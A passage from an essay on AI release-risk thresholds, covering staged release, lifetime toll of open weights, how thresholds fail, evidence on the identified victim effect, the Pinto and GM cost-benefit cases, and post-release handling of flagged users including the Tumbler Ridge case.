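A developer should compare each release with both the previous model and a fixed reference point. It should also apply the cap from Step 2 to the system's whole risk to the worst-placed group, not just the increase from the latest release. Marginal risk is relevant to whether withholding a system would help, but a low marginal risk doesn't mean the system is safe. For example, if two companies' chatbots both give heart patients the same lethal advice, each company can truthfully say that the patients could have got it from the other chatbot.

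### Step 6: Allow for uncertainty

The threshold has to specify which forecast figure it applies to. The earlier forecast for unsafe self-harm replies had a middle estimate of 37 injuries per billion replies, an average of about 120 and an upper end of 750. If the review point were 100 injuries per billion replies, the middle estimate would fall below it and the other two would exceed it.

ONR tells its inspectors to compare realistic best estimates with its limits, because the limits came from real industrial data. That makes sense for a nuclear plant, whose engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but chatbot developers know far less about how often bad advice leads to injury. They should use the average for the toll and for choosing precautions, since errors there will partly cancel out over many decisions. For the cap on individual risk, they should use the upper end of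 the range, because an underestimate could leave a few people in grave danger, and being too cautious about others wouldn't protect them. Raman and colleagues also recommend building a safety margin into thresholds to allow for errors in the estimates.

Using the upper end of the range rewards a developer for learning more, because a better study of how users act on advice could narrow the range enough for a system to pass. The study wouldn't make the system safer, though. HSE makes the same point about machinery, where inspecting a part more often helps engineers predict when it will fail but doesn't prevent the failure unless somebody acts on the result.

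A strict upper bound on the failure rate could keep a good system off the market indefinitely, because some of the evidence comes only from real use. Developers usually address this with *staged release*. They start with few enough users that even the worst plausible failure rate would hurt very few people, and expand as the evidence improves.

For example, at a rate of 750 injuries per billion replies, four million replies would cause three injuries on average. If none occur, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 750 per billion. The developer can then serve another four million replies, expecting at most three injuries, and if there are still none, the upper bound falls to 375 per billion. Doubling the total eight times in this way would take it from four million replies to about a billion. Some injuries would probably occur along the way. Five in the first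 128 million replies would suggest a rate of 39 per billion, with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 82.

The arithmetic holds only if the developer hears about every injury, which it won't. The developer should therefore also count unsafe replies, ask consenting users what they did next, and leave enough time between stages for harm to appear. The early users also have to resemble the later ones, because a trial among programmers gives little evidence about the risk to elderly heart patients.

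Calling a product a "preview" doesn't justify exposing people to a higher risk. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation won't accept short duration as the only argument for a period of heightened risk, or let a company rely on averaging the risk over a longer time. It also warns inspectors to be wary of companies that keep extending the period. The same warning would apply to many software products that stay in "beta" for years.

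### Step 7: If the weights will be public, estimate the lifetime toll

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so a yearly estimate is not enough. It should add up the harm over the whole time that people will use the model:

lifetime toll = Σ *U*ₜ × *r*ₜ

Here *U*ₜ is the total number of uses in year *t* across all copies, including modified ones, and *r*ₜ is the expected number of people harmed per use in that year.

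Suppose a flaw would kill five people a year. If the company hosts the model itself and fixes the flaw after three months, about one person dies. If it has instead published the weights and use of the flawed version halves every year, ten people die in total. If use falls by only a fifth each year, 25 die. A limit of five deaths a year would allow all three releases.

The harm per use can also rise as people remove the safeguards or connect the model to more powerful tools, or fall as others build defenses. Evaluators should therefore test a copy with its safeguards removed. Hosting the model for a few months before publishing the weights is a good way to learn how often it fails in ordinary use, but it shows very little about what modified copies will do.

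The developer should count benefits over the same period as harms, because they last just as long. A free model that runs on a rural clinic's own computer could save lives for years, even after its developer has gone out of business. If equally capable weights are already public, one more release may add little risk. But a developer that uses earlier open models as its baseline has to watch for the same gradual increase in risk as one that uses its own earlier models.

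### How thresholds fail

Even a carefully designed threshold can stop protecting people if the developer is careless, or too eager to release, when applying it.

Averaging risk across groups is probably the easiest mistake to make. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, a risk that would usually count as broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. An AI company may be making the same mistake if it has a single risk figure for all users and no separate one for those who rely on the system most.

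Turnover among users can have a similar effect. HSE's hypothetical person stays exposed for a fixed time, partly so that an employer can't make a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers every few months. If a chatbot's users stay for three months on average, the risk per registered user is a quarter of the risk per user-year, even though somebody is in danger all year.

A developer can also get a system past a threshold by splitting one harm into many categories. If it allows ten deaths a year each for wrong doses, missed drug interactions, delayed treatment and seven other kinds of medical error, a system that causes nine of each will pass despite causing 90 deaths a year in total. This is why ONR expects companies to consider the overall risk of a site. Industrial firms find this hard too. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls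 and colleagues, describes how inconsistently companies apply the tolerability limits when they set targets for single safety systems. Two signs of splitting are a list of categories that grows with each release and a table of results with no total.

A developer can have good reasons to change the baseline it compares new models against, for instance if nobody uses the old reference system any more. An honest developer will report results against both baselines for at least one release, so that readers can see how much of the improvement comes from the switch.

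The last failure is to set the limit after seeing the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organization decides during planning, before it analyzes the risk, how much risk it will accept. People should be suspicious of a limit that is newer than the test results or only slightly above them. If a first estimate shows that a limit was unworkable, the developer should be free to change it. But if the developer forecasts 18 deaths and then adopts a limit of 20, the limit has had no influence on the decision to release.

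## Whether decision makers neglect people they cannot identify

A release threshold protects people only if the board applying it takes the forecast seriously. Many writers on risk doubt that boards will, because people reportedly do more for an identified victim than for a statistical one. Psychologists call this the *identified victim effect*. If the effect is strong, a board might approve a release that it expects to injure a hundred people, even though it would have refused if it had known their names.

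The evidence for the effect is much weaker than its fame suggests. A board should probably worry more about reacting too little to the size of a number and about preferring not to find out who gets hurt.

### The original experiments

A name and a photograph also tell donors a victim's age, sex and appearance, so people who give more to a named child may be responding to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by changing only whether the victim had already been chosen when students decided how much to give. Each student started with $10 in tokens, and half lost it in a card draw. Each student who kept the money could then share it with one who hadn't. Some drew their partner's number just before deciding and others just after, and nobody ever learned who their partner was. Those who had already drawn a number gave $3.42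 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea on 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh. Each earned $5 for filling out a survey and received a letter asking for a donation to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Some people read that the charity had already chosen one of several families described in the letter, and others read that it would choose one later. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't.

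Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, asked students how much they would contribute toward expensive treatment for either one sick child or eight, with or without identifying details. Students would give the most for a single identified child, while identifying all eight made essentially no difference to how much they would give the group. They also reported the most distress about the single identified child.

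*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) provides the most discouraging evidence on whether people can be trained out of the bias. The researchers paid 121 people at a university $5 each and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about one hungry girl and saw her picture, and others read statistics about hunger affecting millions. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

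| Average donation | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| To the girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| To the statistical victims | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent only by reducing what they gave the girl. In another of the team's experiments, adding the statistics to the girl's story cut the average donation from $2.38 to $1.43. People who did arithmetic beforehand also gave less to the girl than people who answered questions about feelings, but giving to the statistical victims did not change. As Small and colleagues point out, there is no correct amount to give, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to everyone else.

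### What happened when others repeated them

In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. This effect is so small that a randomly chosen person who had seen an identified victim would be more generous than one who had seen a statistical victim only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that the three largest studies in the set found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

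Small experiments can't reliably detect an effect of that size. A correlation of 0.05 means the two groups' averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 38 people in each group, roughly as in the token experiment, researchers would get a statistically significant result only about 7% of the time. To be significant, the observed difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation, more than four times the true one. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will greatly exaggerate the effect.

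Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's set of studies. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and after correcting for it, the correlation was 0.002. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also repeated part of *Sympathy and callousness* with a large sample and found no identified victim effect, although they asked about hypothetical donations and the original study used real money.

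Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's main experiment. They analyzed responses from 1,835 of the 2,003 Americans who completed it. About half of those 1,835 were in the original four conditions.

| Who needed treatment | Original average (about 28 people per group) | Replication average (about 230 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| One identified child | 53 | $2.75 |
| One unidentified child | 36 | $2.85 |
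| Eight identified children | 30 | $2.72 |
| Eight unidentified children | 45 | $2.70 |

(The original let people name any sum in their own currency. The replication asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would give.)

Many participants in the replication offered the full $5, which could have hidden some differences, and the results can't rule out an effect as small as the one Lee and Feeley reported. But they do rule out a pattern like the original one. Nationality made a clearer difference. People offered $2.94 for one American child and $2.58 for one Russian child, and the gap was wider for groups of eight. A company with users in forty countries may have more reason to worry that its board feels closer to some victims than to others than that the board can't identify them.

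*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023), the best retest of the "already chosen" idea, reports two experiments with real money and 3,671 people. Participants could take 60 pence for themselves and leave 10 pence for a child in need, or take 50 pence and leave the child 50. When participants knew what each option left for the child, 93% chose the generous option if the researchers had already picked the child, and 92% did if the child had yet to be picked. The second experiment, which gave the child's name, age and photograph, also found no significant increase in generosity. But more than nine in ten people already chose the generous option, so identifying the child could not have raised the share much.

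Other recent results are mixed. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, found no advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about many in donations, volunteering or support for policies. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad*, found that only people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims. In five experiments with 7,996 people, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, found that identifying details strengthened people's feelings but did not increase the sums they said they would give. One experiment found the reverse of the usual effect on donations.

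In the newest human study, *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed 460 people a video about hunger in Somalia and let them donate from a real $2 bonus. People who saw personal stories gave $1.02 on average, those who saw charts and statistics gave $0.86, and those who saw a mixture gave $0.75. The difference between stories and statistics was not statistically significant, but the difference between stories and the mixture was, which fits the older finding that statistics weaken the appeal of a story.

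Identifying a victim seems to make little or no difference to donations on average. It may matter more in some circumstances, but researchers don't agree on which.

There is better evidence that people respond too weakly to numbers. *Helping one or helping many*, a review that pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people, reports that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help. Some later experiments have found the opposite, or no difference. But even where people don't give less to larger groups, they rarely give in proportion. In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, people offered about $2.80 when $500,000 would save one child and $2.71 when it would save eight. A board that reacts this way would be about as troubled by a forecast of ten deaths as by a forecast of eighty.

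### Why donations are a weak guide to releases

A donor relieves suffering that somebody else caused and makes nobody worse off by declining to give, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous system causes the injuries itself. People might take more care over harm they cause, or they might look harder for excuses, and donation experiments can't show which.

The people in these experiments also spent only a few minutes deciding what to do with a few dollars. A release board has days or weeks, expert staff and a written forecast, so passing sympathy should influence it less. It also has a large financial interest in releasing.

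Another difference is that the people a release saves are usually anonymous too. The medical chatbot described earlier would save 300 lives and cause 100 deaths. If the board unconsciously gives every statistical life half its proper weight, it compares 150 with 50 and reaches the same decision. The bias would do more damage when the board compares lives with money. A board that should value preventing a death at $14.1 million but acts as if the figure were $7 million will reject a precaution that costs $10 million per death averted. Neglect of statistical victims is therefore more likely to lead to too few precautions than to reverse a choice between harming some people and saving others.

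### Evidence closer to a release decision

The experiments by Vu and colleagues come closest to harming a stranger for profit, because a participant could gain 10 pence by leaving a child 40 pence worse off than the alternative would. In some conditions, participants could see what they would earn but had to click a button to see what the child would get. More than half didn't click, even though clicking was free and nobody would know whether they had done it. When the selfish option was bad for a child who had not been picked, the share choosing generously fell from 92% to below 60%.

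Of the participants who looked at the information, 97% or 98% were generous, compared with between 26% and 39% of those who didn't. Some of the gap arises because more generous people are more likely to look, but that can't explain why generosity fell overall. An earlier meta-analysis by several of the same researchers, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, also found that letting people avoid the information lowered the share of generous choices by 16 percentage points.

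The experiment involves only pennies, and the child ends up with a smaller gift, not an injury. But a developer can face a similar temptation. If it counts unsafe replies but never studies how many people act on them, it can go on believing that few are hurt. The experiments suggest that even decent people take advantage of this kind of uncertainty, whether or not the victim has been identified.

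In research on punishment, which involves deliberate harm, being identified can work against a person. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more severely than unidentified ones. *What's in a Name* later found roughly the reverse in three experiments with 3,988 people. Participants judging an alleged case of sexual harassment thought an offender less blameworthy if they knew his first name, while knowing the victim's first name didn't help her. A research plan titled *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* calls the evidence mixed, which seems right. The evidence offers little support for a general rule that people are kinder to anyone they can identify.

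Medicine seems a better comparison, because doctors routinely make decisions that help most patients and injure a few. In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that doctors were more willing to order a cheap extra test for one patient than to recommend it for a group of similar patients. But the cases were hypothetical, and a later study by Michael DeKay and colleagues found no clear difference between preferences for vaccinating one patient and preferences for vaccinating a thousand.

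The claim that societies spend lavishly on rescue but neglect prevention relies heavily on anecdotes. Small and Loewenstein write that the money donated for Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well, might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care. Small and colleagues add the case of a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific, whose rescue attracted more than $48,000. These cases are famous because they raised so much money. Nobody keeps a list of the identified children whose appeals failed, so the anecdotes can't show how identified victims usually fare.

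None of these experiments asked people to approve a product that would injure strangers. A large developer could easily run one that does, by giving its staff two versions of the same release forecast, one of which says that a sealed file already lists the people who will be hurt. With about 65 people per version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference as small as the one Lee and Feeley found would take nearly 1,600 per version.

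### What a release board can do

The bias may be small or absent, so a board shouldn't adopt elaborate or expensive measures to correct it. Most of the sensible checks take little time or money, and several would be good practice even if nobody were biased.

| Check | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Give the toll both as a count and as a rate | Not on release decisions |
| Ask about one victim before asking about all of them | Yes, on hypothetical donations, where it made people more sensitive to numbers |
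| Apply the same rule before and after a victim is named | No |
| Ask whether the decision would change if the victims were known | No |
| Show the board the harm before it votes | Indirectly, in experiments where people could avoid looking |
| Teach the board about the identified victim effect | Yes, on donations, where it only reduced giving to the identified victim |

Giving both a count and a rate helps because either can mislead on its own. For the earlier chatbot with ten million users, "one in 100,000" sounds negligible and "100 serious injuries" sounds alarming, though both describe the same harm. Small and colleagues explain that ten deaths seem a calamity in a community of 200 but minor among millions. This sensitivity to the share of a group that is harmed is one explanation for the identified victim effect, and Jenni and Loewenstein found more support for it than for the three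 others they tested. Majumder and colleagues cite a later replication that casts doubt on one of the main studies, so it's unclear how much the choice of format matters. Giving both figures at least stops a manager from reporting only the one that helps their argument.

Asking about one victim first, which psychologists call *unit asking*, has the best experimental support. In one experiment by Moche and colleagues, people considered buying Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who first said how much they would give to one child offered about $90 for all 20, compared with $47 from people asked only about the whole group. A board could ask its members what they would spend to spare one user a serious injury, and then what they would spend to spare a hundred. A member who answers $1 million and then $5 million has to explain why the other 99 people add only $4 million. The method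 reveals such gaps, but not which of the two answers is wrong.

Decision makers who apply the same rule before and after a victim is named place the same value on preventing a death both times. Suppose a board rejects a $20 million fix that would prevent one expected death, then approves an equally effective $50 million fix after a newspaper publishes a victim's photograph. Unless the death revealed something new about how dangerous the system is, such as a higher failure rate or a group in serious danger, the board was wrong either to reject the first fix or to approve the second.

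The board can usefully ask whether its decision would change if it knew who the victims would be. The answer will nearly always be yes, because a developer that knew who was going to be hurt could warn them. The board shouldn't stop the release for that reason alone, but it should look for ways to find and protect the people at greatest risk. It can then imagine that it has a list of the victims' names but no way to warn them or block the dangerous replies. If it would still cancel the release, it should ask whether it is reacting to the names or has noticed a real objection, for example that the people on the list never stood to gain from the product.

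Adding a harrowing personal story to the forecast may backfire. The mixture of stories and statistics raised the least money in the Somali experiment, and Lee-Robbins and Adar cite evidence that focusing on individuals can reduce support for helping when the public blames people for their condition, as it often does with obesity. A board that reads about one user who misused a drug might blame the victims for the harm they suffered.

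Boards that use AI models to help review a release should check the models for the same bias. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of the classic donation experiments on 16 models in 51,955 trials. On average, the models gave somewhat more to identified victims, but they varied widely. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave $4.36 of a hypothetical $5 to an identified victim and $3.18 to statistical ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to an identified victim and $3.95 to statistical ones. Teaching the models about the bias left their giving to identified victims unchanged and reduced their giving to statistical victims, the opposite of the lesson's effect on people in 2007. Telling the models to think step by step nearly tripled the gap in giving, and only an instruction to reason about cost-effectiveness and the whole population removed it.

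The trials took place in March and April 2026, so newer models may behave differently. A board can test its own model by giving it the same forecast several times with names and several times without, then comparing the recommendations.

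## Whether and how to write the estimate down

A release board that does its job will have a written estimate of how many people the product will probably injure. Without it, nobody can check the forecast or ask why the company refused a precaution. But once people get hurt, a lawyer may read the estimate to a jury as proof that the company knew and didn't care.

American car makers have long faced this problem, and their cases suggest that a written estimate carries a real legal risk but that going without one is no safer.

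### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the lower figure in 1981.

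The popular version of the story comes from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which blamed Ford's delay in fixing the Pinto on a "cost-benefit analysis" that put a price on human life. The magazine printed the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. At $200,000 per death, and smaller sums for each burn injury and burned vehicle, the benefits came to $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost about $137 million.

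The law professor Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most people had misunderstood this document. According to a summary by the trade publication WardsAuto, it concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes in the Pinto. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, and it didn't compare the cost of a fix with the cost of lawsuits.

Even the source of the $200,000 is disputed. The economist Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, says Ford took it from typical court awards, while Simons, following Schwartz, says a federal agency supplied it. Either way, the figure was too low. The change would have broken even at about $690,000 per death, roughly $5 million in today's money and about a third of the value of a statistical life (VSL) that American regulators now use.

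Schwartz still thought it plausible that Ford had turned down improvements costing about $9 per car to save money, knowing that this made deaths more likely. The appeal court relied on Ford's crash tests and on a different document, a 1971 report that recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protections costing $4 to $8 per car. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) gives some of the accident figures Schwartz collected. Each year, Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. In a rougher comparison limited to rear-end fires, their death rate was about 22% higher than that of other small cars.

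Ford also faced a criminal trial for reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in Indiana in 1978, when a vehicle struck their Pinto from behind (Becker and Jipson, 2000, *The pinto legacy*). According to the law professor Richard Epstein, the judge excluded Ford's tests on pre-1973 Pintos, which limited what prosecutors could show about the company's knowledge. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

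### The Malibu verdict

General Motors had a document much more like the one in the Pinto legend. In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life".

The memo was central to a 1999 trial in Los Angeles. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend suffered severe burns. Their lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have removed the danger for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The court later cut the punitive damages to around $1 billion.

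Viscusi thinks GM's numbers were the problem. At $7 million per death, a typical estimate by economists when the case came to trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car, while moving the tank would have cost $8.59. This comparison overstates the case for moving the tank, because it ignores inflation since the 1970s and assumes that the change would have prevented every death. But even if $8.59 in 1973 was equivalent to $33 by 2000, the change would have been worth making if it prevented a little under half of the deaths.

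### What mock jurors punish

*Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether a better analysis would have protected the companies. Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service a written case about a car maker that had declined to spend $40 million, or $400 per car, on a change that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Each person read one version of the case and decided whether to add punitive damages. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with 206 people, which Viscusi reports in *Punitive Damages* (2002).

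| What the company had done | Share wanting punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $800,000, from court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that nobody used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

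Doing an analysis hardly affected whether people wanted to punish the company, but it usually increased how much they wanted it to pay. The company that followed the regulators' own practice did worst. Explaining what such studies are for brought the median award back down to $1 million. (The drop from 85% to 76% could easily be chance, with only about a hundred people per version.)

Viscusi suspects that the company's figure acted as an anchor. Jurors who read that the company valued a death at $3 million may have felt they had to name a larger sum to make it care more. This fits the results well, since the awards rose with the figure the company used.

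Hindsight probably makes jurors harsher too, because they know that somebody died and that a cheap part might have prevented it. In a 1990 case about an escalator's stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that an injured passenger comes to court "as a person, not a probability", while jurors can't see the people who would get hurt if the button were harder to find. But somebody died in every version of Viscusi's case, so hindsight can't easily explain why the awards differed. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, also disputes the broader claim that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages.

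Some jurors may have objected to an analysis that reduced deaths to court payouts. That could explain the second row, but not the much larger award in the third. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the results unsurprising after the Pinto controversy, which had given cost-benefit memos a bad name.

There is also a more rational explanation. In the version without an analysis, the company thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it would be significant, whereas the companies that did an analysis had put a value on the expected deaths. Punitive damages often depend on whether a defendant consciously disregarded a danger, so a juror could reasonably treat these companies differently. The change would also have cost $4 million per death averted, less than the $7 million standard that Viscusi applies to the Malibu, so the mock jurors may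 have been right that the company should have made it.

In the experiments, people decided written cases alone. According to Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large companies, Exxon funded Viscusi's work on punitive damages in 1998, while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill. The magazine doesn't link the money to these experiments. Still, the follow-up came from the same researcher, so a replication by somebody else, using groups that deliberate, would be stronger evidence. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did, which is somewhat reassuring for companies because judges can reduce awards.

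### Whether the calculation is itself a wrong

Simons argues that going ahead after a sound analysis isn't in itself evidence of guilt. Suppose two companies sell identical chatbots with identical safeguards, but only one has written down how many deaths to expect. The same number of people will die either way. The forecast makes it easier to prove the company was aware of the risk, but it doesn't make the risk less justified, and a good analysis may show the company had sound reasons to accept it.

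Viscusi likewise thinks liability should depend on the decision, not on whether the company analyzed it. The law sometimes even encourages the analysis. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's supreme court clarified its rules on defective designs. According to Schwartz, the clarified rules invited manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits.

Heinzerling and the Malibu juror each express a version of the opposing view, that putting a price on people's lives and then declining to pay it wrongs them. This view has some merit. If a friend calculated whether rescuing you was worth the gasoline, you could fairly complain even if the answer was yes. But a company with millions of customers sets a price on safety whether or not it calculates it.

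The objection is much stronger when the company uses its own legal costs as the price of the harm. In a lawsuit over a seatbelt, the plaintiffs' expert testified that Ford would predict the deaths and injuries from a defect, add up what they would cost in litigation, and leave the defect alone if fixing it cost more. This calculation ignores the victims' own losses. An AI developer should therefore keep its expected legal costs out of the safety calculation.

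### Why avoiding the estimate doesn't help

Many engineers have responded to these cases by writing less. A contributor to the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) complained that the threat of lawsuits had an "absolutely chilling effect" on the free flow of ideas. GM gave staff a list of words to avoid in reports, which included "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous" and "safety".

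In the 2000s GM sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and sometimes disabling the airbags. Officials classified the fault as a matter of "convenience". In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but Viscusi found no sign that it had ever estimated how many people would die without one. It finally recalled the cars in 2014, after 13 deaths by its own count. At the value of a statistical life used at the time, $9.1 million, preventing those deaths would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the figure to $455 million. GM could not have known these totals in 2007, but a rough forecast might have changed its decision. Viscusi suspects that the lack of an estimate was a reaction to earlier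 verdicts, though there is no direct proof of this.

Leaving the estimate unwritten doesn't offer much legal protection either. In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, and courts can treat wilful blindness to a flaw as knowledge of it. An AI developer's test results, chat logs and internal messages will exist whether or not anyone compiles them. In front of a jury, a lawyer can multiply the failure rate by the number of users, and a developer that never wrote down its estimate will have no record of why it went ahead.

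Hiding a document can hurt a company more than having written it. The Los Angeles Times (2004) describes a Mississippi judge who threw out a verdict in Ford's favor because the company had not handed over thousands of pages until the trial began. Sending the analysis through lawyers may keep their legal advice confidential, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A company also usually can't keep an analysis secret while relying on it as a defense.

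### What the record should contain

A good record lets an outsider see what the board knew and why it decided as it did. The board should finish the record before it votes, and add any later corrections as dated notes without changing the original.

| Entry | What to write | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Middle estimate, average and range, with the period and number of uses | Counting only unsafe replies |
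| Who bears the risk | The risk to the worst-placed group, and whether its members benefit | One average for all users |
| Benefits | Who gains and how strong the evidence is | Lives saved that nobody has tried to count |
| Precautions | Cost and harm averted for each option, and the reason for every refusal | Listing only the ones adopted |
| Decision | Who approved the release, who disagreed and why | "The committee agreed" |
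| Reopening | Results that would force a new decision, who watches for them and by when | "We will continue to monitor" |

GM's experience shows why the last two rows need names and dates. Its investigators described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out, and a "GM salute", in which people folded their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible.

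A jury will probably look hardest at the precautions the developer refused. In the earlier example, "too expensive" is a poor reason for turning down the human reviewers. The developer would do better to write that the reviewers would cost another $180 million a year and avert two deaths, and that it is spending the money on a named alternative that should avert more. The most successful company in Viscusi's experiments gave this kind of explanation, but a developer can honestly give it only if it does spend the money that way.

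The wording should be plain. A record that calls deaths "adverse outcomes" is harder for the board to take seriously, and a jury may well think the developer was hiding something.

Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbor to encourage such records. If a company followed the government's methods and used its value of a statistical life, plaintiffs couldn't introduce the analysis as evidence against it. The company would lose this protection if the analysis showed that a precaution was worth taking and the company refused to take it.

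The idea would work badly for AI at present, despite its appeal. Estimates of how many injuries a chatbot causes can be off by a factor of 20, so a developer could often find defensible assumptions under which an expensive precaution fails the test. A safer version would protect only analyses that the developer filed with a regulator before release and later compared with the results.

### Publishing forecasts and results

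Developers can make that comparison in public, at least for failure rates. OpenAI has published some forecasts from its deployment simulations alongside the rates it measured after release. Publishing both helps readers judge how far to trust the next forecast, and a developer that ends up in court can show that it didn't hide what it knew.

To be useful, each forecast needs a date, a range and an exact definition of the failure. Suppose a developer publishes 95% ranges for 20 kinds of failure. If the ranges are accurate, about one result should fall outside its range. If the errors are also independent, four or more would do so less than 2% of the time, so four misses are a good sign that the ranges were too narrow. The direction of the misses also matters, since a developer eager to release will tend to forecast too few failures.

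Forecasts of injuries are much harder to score because most injuries are never reported to the developer. The developer should publish the number of injuries it has confirmed next to the number it forecast, and explain how it looked for them. Otherwise a company that ignores complaints will appear to have a safer product than one that investigates them.

If only one developer publishes these figures, it will look more dangerous than its competitors and will give plaintiffs' lawyers material that the others have withheld. That is a strong argument for requiring every large developer to publish them, using the same definitions.

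## What changes after release when victims become known

Once a system is running, complaints, monitoring and flagged accounts start to show who some of its statistical victims are, or who is likely to hurt them. The developer can then warn one user or call the police about another, and has much less excuse for doing nothing.

How much it can do depends on how narrowly it can locate the danger.

| What the developer knows | How it usually finds out | What it can do |
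|---|---|---|
| Some users are in danger | Failure rates and forecasts | Improve or restrict the whole system |
| A particular group is in danger | Complaints with something in common | Warn the group or block the dangerous answers |
| This user is in danger | A flagged conversation or a call from a relative | Step in, or alert someone who can |

In the earlier example of the heart patients, the developer may at first know only that about a hundred users a year will be harmed. If the first dozen complaints all mention the same drug, the developer knows which group is in danger. If a woman writes that she has just taken three times her usual dose, it knows that she in particular is in danger.

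Even after flagging a conversation, a developer seldom knows that the particular user will be harmed, because most flagged users will not be. But the developer doesn't need near certainty to have a good reason to act when helping one user takes so little effort. Ignoring repeated warnings can also make a company legally reckless rather than merely negligent.

Threats of violence are harder to fit into the table because a flag can identify a possible attacker without identifying the potential victims.

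### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company had handled the shooter's account. An automated system had detected the account, and staff had reviewed whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the police named the shooter, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

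According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Wall Street Journal first reported this debate. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff considered a referral.

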